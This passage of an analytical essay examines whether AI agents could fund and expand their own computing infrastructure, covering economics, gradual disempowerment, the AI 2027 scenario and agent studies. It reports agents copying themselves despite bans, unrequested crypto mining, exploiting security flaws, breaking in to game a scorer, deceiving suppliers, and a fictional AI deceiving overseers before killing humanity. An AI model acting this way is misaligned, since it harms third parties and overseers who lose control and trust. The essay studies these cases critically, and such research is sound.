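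Narayanan and Kapoor have also shifted on automated AI research. In 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that achieving it wouldn't produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) because the outside bottlenecks would remain. They admitted in a footnote that their thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did achieve recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The first question on STABL's agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They now say that they take the prospect seriously and want early warning of it, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

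They have not conceded that AI can already do research by itself. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those with easily checked answers, where progress has been rapid. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they want institutions to change. For example, they respond to the claim that clinical trials will slow down AI-designed drugs by asking how to make the trials faster. If society removes such bottlenecks for everyone's benefit, it may also remove some obstacles for a lone agent.

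### Competition from better-funded AI

An agent with the necessary skills and plenty of willing customers could still lose the work to competitors. In an online discussion in July 2026, one person predicted that AI systems would be copying and maintaining themselves across the internet well before they could improve themselves recursively. Another doubted it for economic reasons, arguing that running Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on one's own machines is so difficult and expensive that people who manage it briefly attract attention online. A smaller model is enough for ordinary users, but not for an AI that has to pay for its own computers, because it is bidding for them against companies, criminals and governments that can all use the best models.

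The doubter compared this with having OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, in 2011. Its owner could probably have become a millionaire, because nobody else had anything close. Anyone who built a business on GPT-3 today would lose to people with the same idea and a much better model. The other person objected that future models might be small and cheap enough to spread anyway, or might write malware that spreads for them. The doubter answered that an AI's success depends on how capable it is compared with its rivals, and that cheaper models would help the rivals too.

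Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents. At that rate, an agent that started with $300 would run out of money in about 19 minutes.

To earn more than it spends in a crowded market, an agent doesn't have to be the best, but it does have to roughly keep up with its rivals, because competition can both lower its income and raise its costs. Suppose customers pay $20 for a job that costs the agent $3. If a company with a better model and cheaper computers starts offering the same job for $2, the agent must either match that price and lose a dollar each time or get no work, even though it is as good at the job as before. The company's demand for computers may also push up the agent's own costs.

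A lone agent's prospects are different in markets that strong competitors don't enter. Some jobs are too small or odd to interest a large company, and others are illegal. The best models may also be used for better-paid work, which leaves the rest for weaker ones. An agent that runs on stolen computing time has almost no costs. A lone agent could also pay to use the same model as its rivals, which would close the gap in ability but give the model's owner a way to shut it off. So the argument from competition doesn't show that a lone agent couldn't survive. Experiments in which agents run real businesses are a better guide to whether it could.

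If an agent starts with $300 and reinvests a profit of 1% a month, it needs about 126 years to reach $1 billion, a reasonable budget for a large data centre. At 10% a month it needs about 13 years, and if it doubles its money every month it needs less than two. Only monthly doubling would get it far before the technology had changed completely, and competitors usually erode profits that high before long.

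All of this assumes that the lone agent is no better than its rivals. If a model well ahead of any on the market escaped its developer and found enough hardware to run on, it would have the kind of advantage GPT-3 would have had in 2011, until its rivals caught up.

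## The case that people will build the infrastructure for AI

A third view is that AI may well come to run and extend its own physical infrastructure, but no agent will have to scheme for it, because companies and governments will hand over the work for profit or for an advantage over their rivals. A lone agent could take many years to turn a few hundred dollars into $1 billion, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much about every ten and a half hours on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI.

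### Why firms would automate their own supply chain

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used for his population of AI copies, now works at METR. In January 2026 she argued in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that firms would soon make use of self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself going with no human labour. In her view, once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and the firms that equip those factories will race to let it, because production would become faster and cheaper.

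She doubts that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is not heavily regulated, and its staff like new technology. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that stage of production itself. If AI takes several more years to gain the necessary abilities, firms will already be using earlier systems for much of the work and could quickly replace them with the latest ones.

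Cotra's figure of a couple of years is far shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but they had users such as hospitals in mind, while she is writing about companies whose product is AI. Her reasons seem strongest for those companies' own research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reported in February 2026 that the leading American labs had begun to automate large parts of their research and engineering. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Her reasons seem weaker for copper mines and power lines, which an AI company can't easily take over and whose owners may have no special interest in AI. Cotra calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

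Chip factories are a harder case. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy Lee disagreed about how much anyone would gain by automating them. Lee asked whether a factory would run much faster without its workers. If not, the owner would save some thousands of salaries and little else. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can easily supply. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the bottleneck is expertise that is hard to write down, such as the settings that keep one particular machine from failing. Cotra thought firms would pay to train AI on that kind of knowledge.

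Lee expects that machines will usually do 95–99% of a job and people will do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. If he is right, AI could do most of the work in a fast-growing supply chain for many years and still depend on people at every stage.

Google has used AI on its own infrastructure for about a decade. In 2018 its DeepMind division let an AI system control the cooling in several data centres. An earlier version had only made recommendations. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy. Operators set the safety limits and could take back control at any time. In 2021 Google researchers described a program that arranges the components of a chip. The company had used the program on its own AI chips, after engineers had decided what the chips should do. Other researchers disputed whether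 it beat existing design software. In 2025 DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had found a better way to assign jobs to the computers in Google's data centres. The new method recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

In all these cases, people chose the problem and decided what counted as success. The AI did a narrow job that was easy to measure, and it played no part in deciding whether Google built another data centre.

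### How fast people are adding hardware

Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, it grew around sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. The estimate covers new sales, so the total stock of chips would keep growing for a while even if sales stopped rising.

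The number of agents that people could run at once grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's figure for agents accounts for chips' memory and the links between them as well as how much arithmetic they can do, because running an agent depends on all three.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up what five companies expected to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. Amazon planned $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. The total is up to $828 billion, compared with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States is spending on defence this fiscal year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that the first four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84%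 more than a year earlier. AI developers also pay to use computers that others own. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

These sums show that people will pay for the hardware without an agent tricking them into it. The third view also includes the claim that AI is taking over the work of building the hardware, which the sums don't show.

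Governments also have a military motive to build infrastructure for AI. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss an "industrial explosion" that begins with AI directing human workers and leads to machines that build more machines without human labor. They suggest that a country whose economy grew to twice the size of its rival's might gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. The figure is speculative, but a government that feared it might be true would have a reason to let AI run factories before a rival did.

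### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people who willingly hand over the work to AI might not stay in charge, even if AI improved slowly and no AI ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies and governments serve people fairly well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people's work, which the researchers think matters more. Pay for work makes up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend, and states educate their citizens partly because they need skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

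AI that does the work better and more cheaply would weaken that dependence through several changes, each of which makes the others harder to resist. A firm that insisted on having people check its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. Employers would stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make the switch to AI more likely. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies earning those profits could use them to influence the state.

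People might keep their wealth but lose their share of influence, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. Almost all economic activity would eventually go into running AI, including "building vast computing infrastructure". In absolute disempowerment, AI firms would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people would struggle to meet basic needs. In either case, AI would end up with the industrial base that the lone agent would have needed, without any agent having planned it or earned money for it.

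*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to the paper, objects that humans could lose their wages to AI without losing ownership of capital. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to workers and $40 to the owners of capital. If AI takes every job but cannot own property, the human owners receive the whole $100. Even if AIs kept what they earned, governments could take more than half of it in tax and give the money to people. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people end up with most of the power.

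The objection seems right that the human share of income need not fall at all, but it is less convincing about control. An owner who lets AI choose the investments, suppliers and sites, and relies on AI to explain the results, may receive all the profit and have little idea what the business is doing. The response's reassurance is explicitly conditional on AI that tells its owners the truth and represents their interests. According to the response, handing over decisions to such AI could even be an improvement, since people are selfish and make mistakes.

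### A misaligned AI with no need to escape

In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, people also do the building, but the AI has a plan. A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-4, that develops aims its makers never intended. Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre, because the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor, as long as it seems trustworthy.

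In AI 2027, researchers become suspicious of Agent-4, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In the version where the race continues, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gains influence by giving officials excellent advice and by ordinary lobbying. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where governments waive the usual rules and AI plans production. High salaries attract workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere, and Agent-5 guides them through every detail of factory construction by phone and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon and continues building.

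The scenario is fiction, and its later parts are, by its own account, guesses about the strategy of something more capable than its writers. Its most useful point is that an AI that people trust can get far more chips and factories by staying where it is than by running away with a few hundred dollars. Agent-4's patience is harder to believe in on present evidence, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not patient, and people found out.

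Because Agent-5 depends on deception, exposing it in time would wreck its plan. In the scenario's other ending, researchers do this by switching to a design whose reasoning they can monitor. Exposure would do much less against gradual disempowerment, where nobody is hiding anything and each firm has a sensible reason for what it does. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI follow its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

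### Who could still stop it

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out how people would react. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks people who saw their influence shrinking would organise, and that the conflict could slow AI down or change its course well before the scenario played out. His historical examples show that societies do push back against technologies, but not that they would succeed with AI.

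Investors can also resist the buildout. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reported Epoch AI's finding that infrastructure spending at five large companies was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations grew by about 23%. Spending would catch up with that cash around the third quarter of 2026. If both rates then continued, spending would be 38% higher than the cash a year later and 91% higher after two years, and outside funding would have to cover the difference. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported that the same five companies had already raised $255 billion from investors by June, more than twice the total for 2025.

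Large technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in value in one day at the end of October, partly because of worries about this spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Yet Fitzgerald found that only Microsoft, of his four companies, lowered its spending plans that month, and it did so because suppliers were late. Investors who lost patience could stop the expansion, but the existing data centres would probably keep running as long as their revenue exceeded the cost of electricity and staff.

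Governments could go further, because large data centres and chip factories are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal under which the United States and China would audit each other's AI chips. Inspectors would be stationed in both chip factories and data centres, and the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at sites it could check. The proposal would need two rivals to agree, but governments wouldn't have to track down copies of an agent scattered across the internet.

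All of these powers depend on AI still needing many people. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems rely on the work of tens of millions. If that number fell to a few hundred, an AI could keep operating with a small group of workers it had bribed or threatened, even if everyone else wanted it to stop.

### What "autonomously" would still mean

A data centre that AI designed, built and ran would still belong to a company, which could sell it, rent it to a competitor or replace the AI that did the work with a newer model. The AI industry could therefore keep expanding without any particular AI gaining from it. In the story, Agent-4 avoids this by making its successor loyal to itself, but an ordinary model that helps build a better one helps its owner rather than itself.

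"Autonomously" would then describe how the work gets done. AI could choose a site, order the parts and direct the construction without approval for each step, while still spending an owner's money on the owner's project. It would be autonomous in a stronger sense if it could decide what the hardware was for, or carry on after the owner withdrew the money and told it to stop. Outsiders might struggle to tell when AI had reached that point. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people could be replaced.

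## Does acting without a prompt mean having goals of its own?

An agent would need a goal of its own to decide for itself what its hardware is for, and acting without a prompt doesn't give it one. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep a website online, and one night the agent rents a second server. Several quite different things could explain that, and people often treat evidence for one explanation as evidence for another.

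### A timer, a step or an aim

The agent may have started work without a message just because a timer started it at three in the morning. It then checked the site and found the pages loading slowly. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent program that also chose its own tasks. One overnight session began when the software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent then chose from its built-in routines for checking and improving its own set-up. But the designers had written those routines, and their rules excluded payments, publishing and destructive changes to the system. An agent under such rules could detect the slow website but couldn't rent anything.

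The owner asked for a working website and never mentioned renting a server. The agent worked out that a second machine would help, so renting it was an instrumental goal. If the owner closed the shop the next day, the agent would have no further reason to keep the server.

The agent might instead have a final aim that nobody gave it, such as controlling more computers. It would have a reason to rent the extra server even if the website ran well on one. This is what people usually mean by an AI having goals of its own. The rental by itself is almost no evidence of such an aim, because an obedient agent could well have done the same.

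An agent given a loose instruction can appear to have goals of its own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes agents that read a user's message and then set their own task. Their programming limits what they can do, but from the outside "it appears they are choosing their own goals". An agent that picks a task because its scaffold prompts it to is still following an instruction.

Training makes it unclear what counts as an aim that nobody gave a model. Developers reward the model for finishing jobs, and it may pick up habits that no one planned. If it learned to collect servers whatever the job, people would have caused that aim without choosing it. For practical purposes, it seems enough to ask whether the aim carries over from one job to the next and persists after the model is told to drop it.

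### What agents do with no task

If models have goals of their own, these should be easiest to see when the models have no task. Szeider (2025), *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles a run. At the start of each cycle, the agent read that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each response served as a private note to itself, and as soon as it finished one, the scaffold started the next cycle with its full history. The agent could also store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly.

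The agent gave itself a project in seven of the 18 runs, including all six on OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. One o3 agent chose ant colonies and designed a search method in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It wrote a program to test the method and, because it couldn't run code, found four bugs by reasoning through what the program would do. In another four runs, the agent experimented on itself. An agent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead and then redesigned the experiment. The agent turned to philosophy in the remaining seven runs, including all three on Claude Opus 4.1. One of those agents started from the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same once every plank has been replaced, and decided that its own identity was more like a jazz improvisation.

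None of the agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. Their only tools were the memory and the messages, so they couldn't have rented a server, but they could have asked for one. The Claude Sonnet 4 agents sent the operator about eight messages a run, so the lack of requests is evidence, though weak, that they weren't seeking more abilities. Ten cycles is a short time, and the instructions described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that spent its time on ants or planks was roughly following them. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data.

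Agents placed in realistic work settings without a specific task have mostly done very little. *Read and Ignore* (2026) placed ten models in public service settings with files to read. When the instructions left the task open, 80.3% of runs were idle, and only 18.7% produced a piece of work or a task that the agent had chosen. The agents read a great deal, and they spent over a quarter of all their turns rereading files. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. When given an explicit task, agents produced something in 86% of runs, although half the time they didn't read the records they were supposed to summarise.

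Some of this passivity comes from text that people wrote. According to *OpenLife* (2026), which followed six agents on the chat service Discord, OpenClaw's default instructions include the sentence "You have no independent goals" and forbid the agent to seek resources, power, copies of itself or its own survival. Designers can evidently raise or lower how often agents act unprompted. At first the six agents mostly answered people and one another, but after the designers changed the set-up, messages that the agents started themselves came to dominate. The study counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so it measured how often agents start messages unprompted, not whether they have goals of their own.

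### Copying itself to keep a service running

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation similar to the website example. Agents ran an online service on a cluster, which is a group of machines that share work, and the study recorded whether they copied themselves. It covered 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 21 versions. Each version tried two jobs ten times.

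In the first job, traffic rose and the service slowed down. The agent's instructions were to take "appropriate measures" to make the service healthy again, with no mention of copies. The usual remedy for heavy traffic is to add copies of the service, which here meant the agent copying itself. Zhang and colleagues treated three copies as enough and counted any more as overuse.

The second job was to keep the service continuously available. The agent read that the cluster was short of resources and might cut services back, and an automated process then began removing its copies. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate installation that the process wouldn't remove.

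| Model | Overuse in heavy traffic | Overuse while the cluster removed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |

On each job in Zhang and colleagues' study, more than half of the 21 agents made too many copies at least once, but only seven did so in at least half of their trials on the first job, and eight on the second. The study's conclusion that over half of the agents have a "pronounced tendency" towards uncontrolled copying is therefore true only if making too many copies once counts as such a tendency.

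The results in the table also don't look like those of models that aim to multiply. A model with that aim should make too many copies on both jobs, but Claude Sonnet 4 never did on the first and nearly always did on the second, and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba showed the reverse pattern. The task and the models' clumsiness each seem to explain more than any standing preference. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B made too many copies in 70% of trials on the first job without step-by-step reasoning and in 50% with it. In one record with reasoning, it went from one copy to two, saw that the load hadn't fallen, and checked whether the new copy was running before adding any more. On another occasion, a version of Qwen3-8B looked up the first service in alphabetical order and expanded it, although that service was unrelated to the job.

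A variation on the first job is more worrying. The researchers told four models that they were "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources". Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini went from copying itself in nine of ten trials to two. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, still copied itself in nine. The paper's text describes the Claude models as fully compliant, but its figures show Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in all ten trials despite the ban. This is like the agent in the website example renting a second server after the owner told it not to rent anything.

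The researchers then kept the ban and threatened to replace the agent with another if it failed. If survival mattered to these models for its own sake, the threat should have made a large difference. But o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two, and the other three models copied themselves as often as before. Zhang and colleagues describe o4-mini's change as a concerning readiness to ignore limits when self-preservation is at stake, but one extra trial and two cases of overuse are weak evidence for that.

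The agents also had an easier path than a runaway agent would. They had direct permission to add copies. Agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google copied only their software and settings, while the weights stayed with the companies. Only the open-weight agents had to install a full model on new machines.

### Unrequested mining at Alibaba

The case people most often cite as an AI seeking resources for itself comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-linked team about training an agent model called ROME. Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a bad setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, and when the researchers compared the firewall's records with their own, the suspicious traffic matched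 periods when an agent was using tools and running code.

Researchers found that an agent had used some of the chips provided for its work to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened an unauthorised connection to a machine outside the company. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them. The researchers called the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and responded by creating training examples of safe behaviour.

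Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described this as an agent going rogue and starting a side hustle. The paper supports much less. It doesn't say what the agent's task was, what the agent wrote before it started mining, how much it mined or who would have received the coins. "Instrumental" could mean that the agent sought money because money would help, or only that the mining happened in the course of other work. It also isn't clear that the agent was ROME. The paper describes the incident while explaining how the team made training data, and other, stronger models produced examples for that stage. But it attributes the mining to reinforcement learning, which came later.

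A later social media post, which readers took to be the team's reply, said the model had been assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server and had simulated a miner so that there would be a suspicious program to find. The post also said that everything happened in an isolated test environment and affected nothing outside it, which is hard to reconcile with the firewall alerts and outside connection that *Let It Flow* describes. If the post is right, the model was doing its assigned job very badly. Otherwise, nobody outside the team has enough information to tell what the agent was trying to achieve.

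### Going too far to finish the job

Better-documented cases mostly involve agents that went too far in doing what somebody had asked. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that had sold out. The assistant found a security flaw and used it to reserve places for him months further ahead than the gym's software was meant to allow. When he then asked for a better position on a waiting list, the assistant worked out that one user could cancel another's reservation and took a stranger off the list. The assistant was pursuing the man's aims, using means he presumably wouldn't have thought of.

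The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have had a similar cause, on a far larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day study of the agents, done at OpenAI for METR. Greenblatt (2026), of the safety group Redwood Research, wrote in a summary that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how an automatic scorer was marking their test, so that they could trick it. Some wanted shared infrastructure or passwords, which are resources, but they wanted them while trying to pass the test.

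METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers more companies. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and drew on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed privately, and its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. An agent that overstepped could, for example, take or use resources it wasn't supposed to have. But outside artificial scenarios, METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power".

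That is the best evidence available on whether companies have caught agents gathering resources for their own goals, but it has gaps. METR published the underlying assessment in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. It could count only what companies had noticed and reported, and there may also have been smaller cases that were not "egregious". METR also thought that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation.

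### What would tell the two apart

Nearly all of these cases so far can be explained by agents pursuing assigned tasks too aggressively. Agents given a hard task take whatever helps them complete it, while those without a task mostly explore or wait. The ROME episode might be an exception, but nobody has published enough about it to tell.

Training could still turn a model's zeal for its assigned tasks into a goal of its own. If gaining resources often earns the model reward, it may learn to seek them whatever the task. At first, this would look just like zeal, because the extra resources would often be useful for the task.

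To tell the two apart, someone would have to watch what an agent does when resources stop helping with its task. In the website example, traffic might fall back to normal. An agent whose only goal was to keep the site running could then cancel the second server, but it might also forget to, or keep the server in case traffic rose again, so a server left running would prove little. Stronger evidence of a separate goal would be if the owner closed the shop for good and the agent then renewed the rental, moved it to another account or found another use for the server, since an agent whose only goal was the website would have no reason to do any of those.

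A direct conflict between the agent's task and gaining resources would be better evidence still. Suppose the agent has $20 left and can buy either a repair that will fix the site or an extra server that won't. If it repeatedly bought the server, understanding that it wouldn't help, and did the same when its job was translating letters or booking tables, it would be hard to explain its behavior as eagerness to do its job. Breaking a rule is weaker evidence, because eager agents break rules too.

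Zhang and colleagues came close to running the easiest of these tests. In their description of the first job, the agent is supposed to remove the extra copies once traffic falls. But they told the agent that its task was complete as soon as the load was healthy, and they did not measure whether it released any resources.

Investigators can also read the reasoning that models write while they work. This helped a great deal after the Hugging Face break-in, because an agent's actions alone wouldn't have revealed its concern about a scorer. Written reasoning is weaker evidence that an agent has no other aims, because it can be incomplete or misleading.

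### Whether the difference matters

Whether an agent has goals of its own hardly matters to whoever loses the resources. The stranger lost a spot on a waiting list, and Alibaba, if the paper's account is right, lost computing time.

Whether an agent has goals of its own matters more for how far it would go. An agent that cares only about running a website has no reason to rent a hundred servers if the site needs five on its busiest day, and it should let them all go when the site closes. An agent with its own aim of controlling computers has no such limit. It would also have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, so that people would keep trusting it with servers, whereas too much zeal for an assigned task tends to show up in any test with a hard enough task. An owner who finds an unwanted server can try to deal with zeal by writing clearer instructions or removing the agent's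 permission to pay for things. Clearer instructions worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Limiting permissions would restrict either kind of agent, as long as it couldn't get around the limits.

An agent with no goals of its own could still take the first steps toward self-improvement if its owner gave it a task with no natural end. For example, the owner might replace "keep the website online" with "make this business grow as fast as you can". The agent would also need to make the business profitable.

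## Can it earn more than it costs to run?

An agent pays its own way when its income exceeds what it spends on computing, tools and losses. Losses include refunds, fraud, bad purchases and work that nobody will pay for. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI that could fund itself, give a break-even condition that amounts to this:

expected income ≥ running the model + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

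An agent that only just meets the condition can keep going but can't grow. To grow, it must also save enough to start another copy of itself:

months until the next copy = cost of starting a copy ÷ monthly surplus

### The bill for a server

An agent can pay an AI company by the token to use its model, or it can rent a server and run an open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An agent that pays by the token pays only for what it uses, but the company can cut it off. An agent that rents a server pays by the hour, whether or not it has any work.

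For illustration, we can assume that a server able to run a strong open-weight model has eight specialised chips, each renting for $3 an hour. These are round numbers, and real prices vary a lot with the type of chip and the length of the contract.

- 8 chips × $3 × 730 hours = $17,520 a month
- with about $2,500 for tools, fees and losses, roughly $20,000 a month

The agent breaks even if it earns $20,000 a month, or about $27 an hour around the clock. If starting a copy means paying one month's bills in advance, starting the second copy also costs $20,000.

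| Monthly income | Monthly surplus | Months to fund a second copy | Copies after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | never | 1 |
| $22,000 | $2,000 | 10 | 4 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | 2 | 4,096 |

The last column assumes that every copy earns as much as the first and saves enough to fund another. That is believable for four copies but not for 4,096, which would need enough customers to take in about $123 million a month in total.

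The results depend heavily on the price of renting chips. If chips cost $1.50 an hour instead of $3, the agent that earns $22,000 could fund a copy in about one month instead of ten. The results also depend on keeping the server busy, which requires a steady supply of work that the agent can do well enough for people to pay. No single job has to pay $27 an hour, because one server can work on many jobs at once.

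### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, which tests whether AI can run businesses, began with a very simple one, a vending machine. In the *Vending-Bench* simulation (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. The agent looked up wholesalers and emailed them orders, and another model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

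The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task finished with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet was unreliable, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run it treated its orders as delivered when they hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model had runs that went wrong, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the model's memory filled up, so more memory probably wouldn't have prevented them.

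Net worth also overstates how well these agents did, because it includes unsold stock. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In the run where its net worth was highest, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its storeroom. It built up a large stock of drinks, which it couldn't have used to pay for a server.

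*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' benchmark, scores agents only on cash. It runs for a simulated year and adds late deliveries, customers who demand refunds, and suppliers who overcharge or go out of business. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average of just over $8,000. By late September, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a page that tracks the scores, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best AI score. The best AI score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take almost five years to reach $63,000, though there's no particular reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

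The gap between the best models and the ones an independent agent might run for itself is smaller. Chinese developers release the weights of many of their models, and Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models are about 111 days behind Western ones on this test. The best Chinese entry, GLM-5.2, made $8,314.

A year in the simulation takes 60–100 million output tokens, which would cost $2,400–4,000 at Fable 5.2's price. The text that the scaffold sends to the model with each message might add up to about $3,300. An agent that earned as much as GPT-6 Astra and paid Fable 5.2's prices would keep at least half of its $15,015 profit after these costs. The real margin may be better. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, says that the model's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts that charge in full, the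 scores already account for $6,000–10,000 in computing costs.

In the simulation, the best agents can probably earn enough to pay for their own computation. But one vending machine's yearly profit wouldn't cover a month of the eight-chip server in the example. The agent would need about 16 machines to pay for the server all year, and people to stock them. Tests of larger businesses are only starting to appear. *AutoVend* (2026) examines how agents' performance changes with the scale of a vending business, and lists other tests in which agents run online shops or a supermarket.

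Some of the simulated profit also comes from cheating. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An earlier model, Opus 5, invented quotes from competitors, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noted that fixing prices with other sellers could break American competition law, but later moved towards doing something similar.

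In a real business, suppliers can stop delivering to an agent that cheats like this, and customers can complain to their banks. The agent might do well for a few months and then lose the accounts it depends on. The simulated scores could therefore overstate what the same behaviour would earn over a year or more.

Competition also lowers the scores. When Andon Labs had the three newer models run machines at the same location, GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 to $10,530, Grok 4.7's from $10,537 to $7,930, and Opus 5.5's from $9,235 to $8,094, though all three still made money.

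### A real shop at Anthropic

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers in a 2025 experiment called Project Vend. They put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money early on, which IntuitionLabs attributes to a discount scheme and other errors.

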